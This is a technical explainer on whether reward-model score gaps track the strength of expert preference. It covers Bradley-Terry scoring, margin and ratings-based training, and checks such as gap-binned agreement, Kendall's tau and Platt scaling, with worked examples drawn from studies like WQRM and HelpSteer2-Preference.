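# Can a learned reward model stand in for expert quality labels? Testing whether its score gaps track expert judgement

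## What is a learned quality scorer, and why use one in place of experts?

A learned quality scorer is a reward model that researchers use to measure how good a text is. It takes a text, usually with the instruction the text answers, and returns one number. Its developers train it on a limited set of human judgements. It can then score any text, including the great majority that no person will judge.

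Scorers are most useful for work that has no correct answer to check against. A computer can check a sum or run code, but the quality of a short story or a consultant's report depends on the judgement of people who know the craft. If a scorer gives one story 8 and another 5, the score gap is 3 points. A researcher who relies on that gap assumes that an expert would also see a difference, and perhaps a clearer one than between stories scored 6 and 5. The researcher can test this assumption by showing the stories to experts.

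### From training signal to measuring instrument

Reward models come from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more. For many tasks, nobody can write the reward as a formula. A person could watch the program and assign rewards, but *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) called this prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. It instead proposed asking people which of two short stretches of behaviour they preferred, fitting a model to their answers, and using the model's predictions as the reward for training the program. The early experiments used simulated robots and Atari games.

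Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the idea to text, with a reward model built on a language model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how engineers now usually build a reward model. They take a language model, which normally predicts the next word, and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into a single number.

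Researchers began using reward models to measure quality largely in work on automatic summarization. The standard measure there was ROUGE, which counts the word sequences a summary shares with a human-written summary of the same document. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) compared ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 news summaries. More than half of the summaries that ROUGE scored as good were not good according to the raters. A reward model trained on part of the ratings matched the rest significantly better than ROUGE did, and it needed no human-written summary for comparison. But they warned that a good reward is "not necessarily a good evaluation metric". A reward has to separate the best summaries from mediocre ones on a single task, whereas a metric should rank texts of all quality levels, across different types and genres.

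*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) then trained larger reward models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and compared them with ROUGE at predicting which summaries people would prefer. On summaries from systems already trained on human feedback, the reward models agreed with people 62% of the time, while ROUGE agreed about half the time, which is no better than chance. By 2022, reward scores were guiding routine decisions, such as which version of a partly trained model to keep, as in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022).

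### What expert judgement costs

An expert label is a judgement of quality (a rating, choice or ranking) by someone with professional skill in the domain. These labels are slow to collect. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on real tasks from many occupations, professionals compared finished pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and each new model needs a new round of comparisons.

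*GDPval* also trained an experimental grader to make the same comparisons. The grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. It is much faster and cheaper than the experts, and the five-point gap looks small, but an agreement rate doesn't show where the extra disagreements fall. If most of them concern one occupation, or the output of one company's models, the grader's results for that occupation or company could be badly misleading.

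A learned scorer reduces the need for human labelling but never removes it, because someone has to label the training data. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoMetrics* that training usually requires thousands of labels, and the training set of Stiennon and colleagues took thousands of hours of paid work. Some researchers therefore use cheaper labels. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained scorers on 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum, treating the story with more upvotes as the better one. Upvotes are plentiful, but they don't come from experts, and Fein and colleagues concede that it is unclear what they reflect besides quality. A scorer trained on upvotes may well predict what professional writers think, but checking this still requires an expert panel, a small group of experts whose judgements are used to test or correct the scorer.

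### The labels a scorer learns from

The simplest label is a choice between two texts written for the same instruction, where a judge reads both and picks the better one. A ranking gives many such choices at once. Ouyang and colleagues had each labeler rank four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. But pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, so 36 of them carry less information than 36 separate choices would.

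Ratings score each text separately, so they record how far apart two texts are, which a single choice between them does not. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study of preferences in creative writing, used a scale from 0 (fundamentally flawed or off-topic) to 3 (creative and fit for publication). Readers can easily disagree on whether a text is a 2 or a 3, and the annotators had eight hours of training before they started. Even careful ratings may be noisier than choices. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared the two methods on material with a known order of quality, and side-by-side comparisons recovered that order better than scoring against a rubric did.

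An edit can also serve as a label. If a professional rewrites a paragraph to improve it, the edited version counts as better than the original, so nobody has to be asked to compare them. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained their Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM) on machine-written paragraphs paired with expert-edited versions, along with ratings from 1 to 10 for each version. They note that edits avoid a weakness of ordinary forced choices, in which the two texts may differ in many ways at once and be equally bad, so that choosing between them gives a model little to learn from.

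The assumption that the edit is an improvement is usually right, but not always. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to make small improvements to summaries, and other people who saw both versions preferred the edited one 84.1% of the time. The figure may be higher for professional writers, since these editors were paid labelers.

### Pairwise accuracy

The usual check on a scorer is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the higher number to the text that people preferred. Take five invented pairs:

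| Pair | Score of left text | Score of right text | Experts prefer | Scorer correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 5.0 | left | yes |
| 2 | 6.2 | 6.0 | right | no |
| 3 | 4.4 | 8.1 | right | yes |
| 4 | 5.5 | 5.4 | left | yes |
| 5 | 3.9 | 6.3 | right | yes |

The scorer is correct on four out of five pairs, so its pairwise accuracy is 80%. Guessing would average 50%. Pair 4, with a gap of 0.1, counts as much as pair 3, with a gap of 3.7.

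A score of 100% is rarely a sensible target for a reward model, because people disagree with each other. The labelers in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on their judgements matched the labelers who supplied the training data 72.4% of the time and other labelers 69.6% of the time. A score of about 70% is therefore a strong result.

A reward model's accuracy also depends on the pairs used to test it. Reward models reach 95% on the objective tasks of *RewardBench* (2024), a standard test for such models, where one answer often contains a plain error. *Beyond Correctness* screened out grammatical mistakes, factual errors and large differences in length, and four standard reward models averaged 52.7% on the remaining pairs. The study kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which answer was better and the ratings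 differed by at least one point, so near-ties do not explain the drop.

### Trained scorers and prompted judges

Researchers can also skip the training and ask a general language model which of two texts is better, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. In this report, "scorer" refers only to a trained model. A trained scorer learns its standard of quality directly from labels, while a prompted judge relies on its general training and the wording of the prompt. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) notes that different prompts can yield different scores for the same quality. On the Reddit stories of Fein and colleagues, the best trained scorers agreed with human preferences 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best prompted model of early 2025. A judge that answers only "A" or "B" also produces no score gap.

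### Three uses of a score

Researchers use scores to choose among candidates, compare groups, and study how quality correlates with other properties. Evidence that justifies one use may not justify the others.

Choosing among candidates demands the least of a scorer. In best-of-N selection, a language model produces N candidates for one instruction and the researcher keeps the one with the highest score. Chakrabarty and colleagues did this with 20 edited versions of each draft. Only the order of the scores matters, so a scorer that ranks all the candidates correctly will always find the best one, whatever the gaps between its scores. The relevant evidence is the scorer's accuracy on the kind of candidates it will face, especially the best ones, because a mistake there changes which text is kept.

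A scorer can be poor at judging single texts and still compare groups or systems well by their average scores. Böhm and colleagues found that ROUGE could hardly tell a good summary of a document from a mediocre one, but it ranks summarising systems reliably when its scores are averaged over many documents. Averaging cancels out errors on single texts if they are unrelated to which system wrote the text, but errors that favour one group remain however many texts are included. When Chakrabarty and colleagues compared award-winning authors with language models by their average WQRM scores, the result therefore depended on WQRM not being biased towards either human or machine prose, which pairwise accuracy on a mixed set of pairs cannot establish.

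Correlation raises a similar problem that is harder to see. Suppose a researcher uses the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues to test whether shorter summaries are better. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people favoured the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the model gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time. Because the model favours longer summaries, the study would understate the benefit of shortening them even if the model were highly accurate overall. The researcher needs to know whether the score moves when the property changes and quality does not. Ryan and colleagues measure something close to this, which they call stability, by rephrasing or reordering a text in ways meant to preserve its quality and recording how much the score shifts.

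### The same order with different spacing

Averages and correlations both depend on the size of score gaps, and pairwise accuracy contains no information about size. An invented example makes this plain. Experts agree that four texts written for the same instruction run from worst to best in the order P, Q, R, S, and two scorers rate them:

| Text | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2 |
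| Q | 4 | 7 |
| R | 5 | 8 |
| S | 9 | 9 |

Both scorers order all six pairs of the four texts correctly, so each has a pairwise accuracy of 100%. They are interchangeable for best-of-N selection, since both give S the highest score. But Scorer 1 puts S far above the other three texts, whereas Scorer 2 gives three of the texts similar scores and P a much lower one.

Now suppose that one writer produced P and S and another produced Q and R. Scorer 1 gives the first writer an average of 5.5 and the second 4.5, while Scorer 2 gives them 5.5 and 7.5. The scorers rank the two writers in opposite orders, even though they rank every pair of texts the same way.

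Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the same point about training in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks texts, not on how far apart it scores them. They proved that a language model can learn more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from a much less accurate one, if the perfectly accurate model scores likely outputs too close together. Spacing therefore affects learning speed in ways that accuracy doesn't measure, but the result doesn't show which spacing matches differences in quality.

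To decide between Scorer 1 and Scorer 2, a researcher needs to know how clearly the experts favour one text over another. Researchers measure this preference strength by the share of experts who choose a text, by a graded choice such as "slightly better" or "much better", or by a difference in ratings. If nineteen of twenty experts pick S over R, but only twelve of twenty pick Q over P, the spacing of Scorer 1's scores is closer to their judgement.

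## What does a score gap mean, and should it track preference strength?

Whether a reward model's score gaps should reflect preference strength depends on its training. Most reward models learn from people's choices between two texts, and their training formula links the gap to the share of people who choose each text. Others learn from ratings, and their gaps are predicted differences in rating points.

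### Gaps in a scorer trained on choices

The formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each text a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers text A to text B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the gap, r(A) − r(B), affects the result. Solving for the gap gives log(P / (1 − P)), the natural logarithm of the odds that a person chooses A. A gap is therefore a log-odds:

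| Score gap | Odds of choosing A | Probability | Choices for A expected from 20 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 10 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | about 15 |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% | about 19 |

By this formula, the nineteen-to-one choice of S over R corresponds to a gap of 2.9, and the twelve-to-eight choice of Q over P to a gap of 0.4. Scorer 1 gave these pairs gaps of 4 and 2, while Scorer 2 gave them 1 and 5. Scorer 1's gap is larger for the pair on which the experts agree more. This is called monotonic tracking, which means that larger gaps go with more frequent or stronger expert preference, whatever the exact rates. Calibration is stricter because it requires the stated probability to match the observed rate. Scorer 1 is not calibrated, since its gap of 2 implies that 88% of experts will pick Q, and only 60% did.

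Developers train the scorer to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's actual choice. For a gap of 3, the penalty is 0.05 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring text and 3.05 if not. If annotators choose one sort of text over another 73% of the time, the total penalty is lowest when the score gap between the two is 1, so a scorer can in principle learn such percentages from many single choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this method as logistic regression on reward differences, and warns that real labels also reflect fatigue, task instructions and the raters' expertise.

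*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) points out that a dataset usually contains only one comparison of any two texts. One choice cannot show whether 60% or 95% of people would agree with it. The training penalty on that pair keeps falling as the score gap widens in favour of the chosen text, so only evidence from similar pairs and the limits of the model and its training stop the gap from growing. Some developers collect several judgements of each pair but keep only the majority verdict, so splits of 19 to 1 and 12 to 8 become the same label.

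### Scores for different instructions

Suppose a scorer gives two ghost stories scores of 2 and 1, and gives the same scores to two love stories written for a different instruction. If we add 10 to both love stories' scores, each gap is still 1, so the predicted probabilities and the training penalty stay the same. But the love stories now appear far better than the ghost stories. The training data don't favour either version of the scorer, because annotators only compared stories written for the same instruction.

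A trained model won't usually add an arbitrary constant to each instruction's scores, since it scores them all with the same network, but training doesn't constrain the level of those scores. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) found that their best Bradley-Terry model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7 on a standard test set, and they advise comparing a score only with those of other responses to the same prompt. Researchers can still pool gaps from different instructions, because the added constant cancels within each gap. Comparing groups by their average raw scores is safe only if the groups answered the same instructions.

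Developers could remove the restriction by collecting comparisons between texts that answer different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory allows such comparisons and that they would, on average, involve larger differences in quality. These comparisons would put all the scores on one scale, but annotators would have to decide whether a good ghost story is better than a fair love story.

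### Texts that are hard to compare

Even with unlimited data, one number per text cannot always reproduce the shares. Economists often illustrate this with a child who cannot choose between a bicycle and a pony. The child still can't choose if the bicycle comes with a bell, but would immediately pick the bicycle with the bell over the same bicycle without it. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices gives the bicycle and the pony equal scores, and gives the bicycle a much higher score when it has the bell. The model then wrongly predicts that the child will nearly always choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony.

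*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a 1969 experiment with the same pattern. People saw pairs of rectangles and picked the larger. Two rectangles had equal areas, and people chose each half the time when the two were paired. A third was slightly larger than both, and people picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. A Bradley-Terry scorer has to give the two equal rectangles the same score, so it must predict the same percentage for both comparisons with the third.

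He and Natenzon study models that divide the difference in value between two options by a measure of how unlike they are. For a fixed difference in value, choices move closer to a 50/50 split as the options become less alike. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, tested a related model on choices between goods, lotteries and delayed payments. People who faced the same problem twice were 15 percentage points more likely to change their choice on problems with the hardest trade-offs than on those with the easiest.

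None of these experiments used prose, but their findings probably apply to it. An edited paragraph and its original are like the bicycle with and without the bell, while two stories with different plots and voices are more like the bicycle and the pony. At the same score gap, experts may agree less about the stories than about the paragraphs. Monotonic tracking is therefore a claim about averages over many pairs, and a researcher should check it on the kind of pairs the study will use.

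### Divided tastes

A share of 60% can arise because each expert is unsure, or because 60% of experts firmly prefer one text and 40% firmly prefer the other. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases alike. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that when tastes differ, and given unlimited data and a fully flexible scorer, the model's scores rank texts by their average share of wins against the other candidates, a voting rule called the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) had already derived the same result for annotators who differ in ways that the data do not record.

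The rule can give a story a higher score than one that most readers prefer to it. Suppose annotators compare three stories equally often. Story X is strange, and 55% of readers like it best while 45% like it least. Story Y is pleasant, story Z is dull, and 95% of readers prefer Y to Z. X wins 55% of the time against each of the others, so it averages 55%. Y wins 45% of the time against X and 95% against Z, so it averages 70%. Y therefore gets the higher score, although most readers prefer X to Y. Halpern and colleagues note the classic objection that the Borda count can favour bland options over distinctive ones, an awkward property in a measure of literary quality.

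### Gaps in a scorer trained on ratings

A regression scorer learns to predict the rating that annotators gave each text. Training minimises the squared difference between the prediction and the rating, so the best prediction is the mean rating for texts of that kind. If the scorer gives one text 3.5 and another 2, it predicts that annotators would rate them 1.5 points apart on average. This gap is measured in rating points and doesn't directly measure how many people would choose each text.

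Scores can also be compared across instructions if the raters applied the scale consistently. Wang and colleagues trained such a model on HelpSteer2, a public collection of chatbot responses rated for helpfulness from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful), and its scores mostly stayed within that range. But raters may see a much larger difference between a 3 and a 4 than between a 1 and a 2, and a regression scorer reproduces whatever spacing they used.

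### Three measures of preference strength

The share of experts, the graded choice and the difference in ratings can disagree. In the invented cases below, twenty experts compare two stories and also rate each from 1 to 10:

| Pair | Experts choosing A | Usual graded choice | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same story, but B has a spelling error | 20 | slightly better | 0.2 |
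| A is accomplished, B is incoherent | 20 | much better | 6 |
| Two excellent and very different stories | 10 | much better, in both directions | 0 |
| Two ordinary and very similar stories | 10 | slightly better, in both directions | 0 |

The share is identical for the spelling error and the incoherent story because everyone can see both problems. A Bradley-Terry scorer that matched the shares would give both pairs a very large gap. Whitfill and Slocum make the same objection, noting that correcting an obvious spelling error and correcting dangerous medical advice would both win nearly every comparison. The average ratings separate the spelling error from the incoherent story, but they cannot separate the last two pairs. Only the graded choices show that experts feel strongly about one of those pairs and hardly care about the other.

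Annotators often disagree strongly about which response is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual judgements in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, a set of 10,000 response pairs, each compared by four annotators. In 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of MultiPref pairs, some annotators strongly favoured one response while others strongly favoured the other. Most disagreements came from things like length, format and taste, and relatively few came from annotator mistakes.

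Zhang and colleagues found that a regression scorer trained on combined labels gave an average gap of 1.57 rating points on pairs where no annotator dissented from the majority, and 1.34 on pairs where annotators were strongly split. Combining the labels had removed most of the dissent, but training on every annotator's label did not solve the problem either. A large gap from these scorers is therefore poor evidence that people agree.

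Whitfill and Slocum measured preference strength another way, by asking five labelers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Labelers took only 6–10% longer to answer this than to make a plain choice. A model trained on the answers predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. Some of that advantage is expected, since only the first model was trained on the quantity used in the test, but the result does confirm that plain choices leave out much of what people can report about preference strength.

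### Putting strength into training

Developers who want score gaps to reflect preference strength can collect data on strength and train on it. Wang and colleagues did this with HelpSteer2-Preference, which adds graded choices to the HelpSteer2 ratings. Annotators could mark either response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or say that neither was valid. These choices correlated closely with the differences in helpfulness ratings (r = 0.90), though the same annotators gave both in one sitting, which probably raised the figure. When two responses had equal ratings, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

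However, the final dataset contains little information about divided opinion. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs with widely spread judgements or an average near zero, which left 7,118 pairs. A pair of excellent and very different stories would probably have been removed.

They compared two ways of using a grade m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A margin loss subtracts m from the gap before calculating the penalty. A gap of 3 on a "much better" pair then incurs the penalty that a gap of 0 would normally incur, so training pushes it wider. A scaled loss multiplies the ordinary penalty by m, as if the pair appeared m times in the data. Their accuracy on RewardBench was:

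| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, direction only | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry with margin loss | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry with scaled loss | 92.7% |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Regression first, then scaled loss | 93.7% |

The gains are small, and pairwise accuracy doesn't measure whether the gaps came closer to the strength of human preferences. Both methods also change what a gap means. After training with a margin, a gap of 3 no longer means odds of 20 to 1. The scaled loss gives more weight to annotators with strong preferences. If two annotators call A slightly better and one calls B much better, the loss favors B by three to two.

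Margins also require a number for each grade. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses equally spaced numbers by default, which assumes that the step from "slightly better" to "better" equals the step from "better" to "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) instead uses ordinal regression, a statistical method for ordered categories, with the score gap as the predictor. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) treats each grade as an unbiased reading of the probability that people prefer the text. This makes a single "slightly better" equivalent to a divided panel, and the spelling error is a clear counterexample.

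In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), an annotator judges which of two preferences is stronger, say A over B or C over D, without assigning a number to either. Training then pushes the score gap for the stronger preference above the gap for the weaker one. The two pairs can answer different instructions, so this puts gaps from the whole dataset on one scale.

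They tested the idea with Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Its score for a response depends on how much more probable training has made that response. The test data came with ratings from language models, so Chittepu and colleagues could compare each score gap with a known difference in ratings. Rank correlation measures whether larger gaps go with larger differences, and linear correlation measures whether they do so in proportion:

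| Margin used in training | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| The same for every pair | 71.2% | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Difference in ratings | 71.9% | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Inferred, each preference used equally | 80.0% | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Inferred, random pairs of preferences | 71.1% | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A fixed margin achieved nothing, as expected, because it contains no information about which preferences are stronger. Accuracy and the spacing of scores did not improve together. The most accurate model had the worst linear correlation, and the model with the best correlations was no more accurate than one trained without margins. Even the best rank correlation, 0.37, is modest, and the "true" preference strengths came from language models. In a smaller experiment where GPT-4.1-mini judged which preferences were stronger, random pairing raised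 the rank correlation only from 0.14 to 0.16 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

Some adaptive margins are set without any human judgement of preference strength. In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer for role-playing chatbots and set each margin by how much more probability the model assigned to the preferred response than to the rejected one. The full method ranked responses 13% better than plain Bradley-Terry training, though it also added training data. A score gap from such a scorer partly reflects how predictable the text was to the model.

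### How data collection changes the gaps

Developers often build training pairs by having a judge pick the best of a language model's N candidates, then pairing it with one of the others (best-of-N selection). *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what a Bradley-Terry scorer learns from such pairs if the judge never makes a mistake.

They could solve the problem exactly when the rejected text is a separate random draw from the same language model. The score of a text is then the logarithm of how often it wins a best-of-N contest relative to how often the model writes it, plus a constant for each instruction. A text wins only if it beats the other N − 1 candidates. If A is better than a fraction F(A) of what the model writes, and each individual text is rare, the gap between A and B comes to about

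(N − 1) × log(F(A) / F(B))

Suppose A is better than 90% of the model's output and B is better than 50% of it. The gap depends heavily on N:

| N | Score gap | Implied probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 64% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 85% |
| 16 | 8.8 | 99.98% |

The texts and the judge are the same in every row, and the judge would choose A every time. The ranking of texts doesn't change either, so pairwise accuracy would not differ between rows. The gap also grows if the language model writes more texts whose quality falls between A and B, because that lowers F(B) relative to F(A).

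The rejected text usually comes from the same N candidates as the winner. A judge who never errs then always prefers the better text of a pair, and the training penalty keeps falling as the gaps widen, so training does not settle on a particular gap size. Pukdee and colleagues proved that if the scores have a fixed limit, the gaps approach those of the solvable version as N grows. Real judges make mistakes, which should restrain the growth, but the experiments measured the scorers' accuracy rather than the size of their gaps. A gap of 3 can still correspond to quite different levels of expert agreement for different scorers. Researchers who want a probability have to fit a curve from the gaps to experts' actual choices instead of applying the Bradley-Terry formula directly.

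## How is the match between score gaps and expert judgement measured?

The measures in common use run from loose ones, which test only monotonic tracking, to strict ones, which test calibration.

### Agreement by gap bin

The simplest method sorts the test pairs into bins by the size of their score gap and calculates a rate for each bin:

agreement = expert choices for the higher-scoring text / all expert choices in the bin

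If the scorer tracks expert preference, experts should prefer the higher-scoring text about 50% of the time when the score gap is small, and more often as the gap widens. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested WQRM this way against the rankings of nine professional writers. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the gap was 0.5 points or less, and 80% of the time when it was above 3 points. They call WQRM well calibrated on this evidence, but the evidence shows only that agreement rises with the gap, because WQRM outputs no probabilities to compare with these rates.

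Each bin needs enough pairs for a stable rate and a narrow enough range of gaps to be informative. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, a study of machine translation scores, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) used the 300 pairs closest to each gap size. With 100 pairs, the curve fluctuated because a single pair moves the rate by a percentage point. Large gaps are rare, so their bins have to be wider, and the last bin often has no upper limit.

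In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer on users' reactions to chatbot answers and tested it on RM-Bench, a set of paired answers on chat, maths, code and safety. Accuracy on all the pairs was 77–78%, depending on the size of the model. It rose to 87% when they kept only pairs with a gap above 0.2, about half the total, so the scorer must have been right on nearly 70% of the pairs below that threshold. The 87% figure averages over every gap above 0.2 rather than a narrow bin, so it probably overstates the accuracy at 0.2 itself.

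Other researchers group pairs by the human gap. Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Reward*, built scorers for computer-generated images, which annotators had rated from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. They report accuracy for all pairs with unequal ratings, and again for pairs whose ratings differ by more than 0.5:

| Scorer | All untied pairs | Human gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, fully trained | 89.6% | 98.9% |
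| Small model, untrained | 65.6% | 75.0% |

At least about nine-tenths of the large model's errors were on pairs that people rated half a point apart or less. The untrained model got a quarter of the clear cases wrong. But a researcher using a scorer on new texts has only the score gap, and can't tell from this table how far to trust a gap of a given size.

Agreement can also rise with the score gap because of the mix of pairs. If the large gaps mostly separate human stories from machine stories, and experts prefer the human ones, agreement will rise even if the scorer cannot rank two human stories.

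### Rank correlation

Bins use only the expert's choice. If experts also grade how strongly they prefer a text, a researcher can check whether stronger preferences go with larger gaps. In this invented example, each gap is the higher score minus the lower, and a grade is positive if the expert preferred the higher-scoring text:

| Pair | Score gap | Expert's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −1 (slightly prefers the lower-scoring text) |
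| 2 | 0.8 | 1 (slightly better) |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 (slightly better) |
| 4 | 2.4 | 3 (much better) |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2 (better) |

Kendall's tau compares every row with every other row. Two rows are concordant if the one with the larger gap also has the higher grade, and discordant if it has the lower grade. The most common version is

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + E) × (C + D + S))

where C and D count the concordant and discordant comparisons, E counts those tied only in the experts' grades, and S counts those tied only in the score gaps. Here C is 8, D is 1 (rows 4 and 5), E is 1 (rows 2 and 3) and S is 0, so tau-b is 7 / √90, or 0.74. A value of 1 means perfect order and 0 means no relationship.

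Spearman's correlation is Pearson's linear correlation calculated on the ranks of the gaps and grades. Using Pearson's on the raw numbers is riskier because one extreme point can inflate it. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) added such a point to a noisy set of scores, and Pearson's correlation was 0.99 while Kendall's, which also uses ranks, was 0.82.

The direction of subtraction also affects the correlation. If a researcher labels the texts A and B at random and always subtracts B's score from A's, about half the gaps are negative. A scorer that always gives the better text the higher score will then show a strong correlation even if the sizes of its gaps are random, because each gap has the same sign as the expert grade. Subtracting the lower score from the higher removes this effect.

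A high rank correlation can't be used to predict how often experts will agree with a given gap, because doubling every gap leaves the correlation unchanged. The correlation can also fall while pairwise accuracy rises. Jin and colleagues correlated scores with ratings of single images and found that one training method raised a small model's pairwise accuracy from 74.6% to 78.2% compared with ordinary training, but lowered its rank correlation from 0.49 to 0.43.

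### Logistic regression and Platt scaling

To turn gaps into percentages, researchers fit a curve to the experts' choices:

P(expert chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × gap + b)))

This is logistic regression with the score gap as the only predictor. Researchers call it Platt scaling when they use the fitted curve to convert a model's raw scores into probabilities. The fit uses the same penalty as Bradley-Terry training, but the scores are fixed and only a and b change. The slope a is the change in log-odds per point of score gap. A Bradley-Terry scorer with perfectly calibrated gaps would have a slope of 1, and a slope of 0.5 would mean its gaps are twice as large as they should be.

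The constant b should be zero when the choice of which text to label A is arbitrary. Swapping the labels turns a gap of 2 into −2, and A's chances of winning before and after the swap must add up to 100%, which happens only if b is zero. If b were 0.4, whichever of two equally scored texts was labelled A would have a 60% chance of beating the other.

Researchers can fix b at zero or enter each pair in both orders. Both methods give the same curve, but the second entry for a pair adds no information. Chakrabarty and colleagues list every pair both ways in four of the five datasets in their writing benchmark, so the 1,206 entries in one of those datasets represent 603 pairs. Fixing b is essential if every gap is the preferred text's score minus the rejected one's. The recorded outcome is then always A, and a free b would grow without limit, pushing the curve's prediction toward 100% for every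 pair.

A free b is useful when the order of A and B is meaningful. For example, if A is always the human text and B the machine text, a positive b means experts favour the human text more than the scores predict.

The fitted slope can be clearly positive even when the curve has the wrong shape. For example, agreement could climb to 75% and then fall at the largest gaps. Plotting the binned agreement rates over the curve would show that fall.

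### A rough curve for WQRM

The published figures for WQRM allow a rough estimate of its slope. Agreement of 55% is a log-odds of 0.20. If we treat it as the rate at a gap of exactly 0.5, the slope is 0.40 per point. Agreement of 80% is a log-odds of 1.39, and at a gap of exactly 3 that gives 0.46. The two estimates are close, so the table uses 0.43, with b at zero:

| WQRM gap | Estimated agreement | Agreement if the gap were a log-odds |
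|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 62% |
| 1 | 61% | 73% |
| 2 | 70% | 88% |
| 2.5 | 75% | 92% |
| 3 | 78% | 95% |

A researcher who wants 75% agreement with experts needs a score gap of about 2.5 points, on a scale that runs only from 1 to 10. Treating a gap of 3 as log-odds would give an incorrect estimate of 95% agreement. There was little reason to expect this to work, because WQRM's score is a predicted rating.

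These estimates are approximate because the gaps are binned. The first bin holds gaps from 0 to 0.5, and the last holds everything above 3. If their average gaps were 0.25 and 4, the slopes would be 0.80 and 0.35, and the gap needed for 75% agreement could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.2. Such different slopes would also mean that agreement rises quickly at first and then levels off, which a single logistic curve can't reproduce. A proper fit would use the exact gap of every pair.

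The curve also applies only to individual experts. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that WQRM agreed more with the majority of three writers than with single writers, and majority voting itself explains at least part of the difference. If three writers each have an independent 80% chance of choosing the higher-scoring text, their majority will choose it about 90% of the time. A curve fitted to majority votes is therefore steeper and would overstate how often a single expert agrees with the model.

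### Separate data for fitting and testing

A fitted curve partly reflects chance features of the pairs used to fit it, so it fits those pairs better than new ones. Peng and colleagues fitted a and b on half of their RM-Bench pairs and tested the curve on the other half. Pairs that share a text or an instruction should stay on the same side of such a split. For instance, the writers who judged WQRM ranked texts in sets of three, and any two of the three pairs in a set share a text.

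Even a clean split only tests the curve on more pairs of the same kind. Deutsch and colleagues used one year's data to fit a simpler quantity, the smallest gap that should count as a real difference between two translations, and applied it to another year's data. It transferred well for English to German but not for Chinese to English, probably because experts had rated 23% of the Chinese to English pairs as equal in one year and 41% in the other.

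### When agreement doesn't follow an S-shape

With b at zero and a positive slope, Platt scaling always produces a curve that rises from 50% towards 100% as the score gap grows, but expert agreement may not follow that curve. If a fifth of experts dislike a style that the scorer rewards, agreement may level off near 80% however large the gap becomes.

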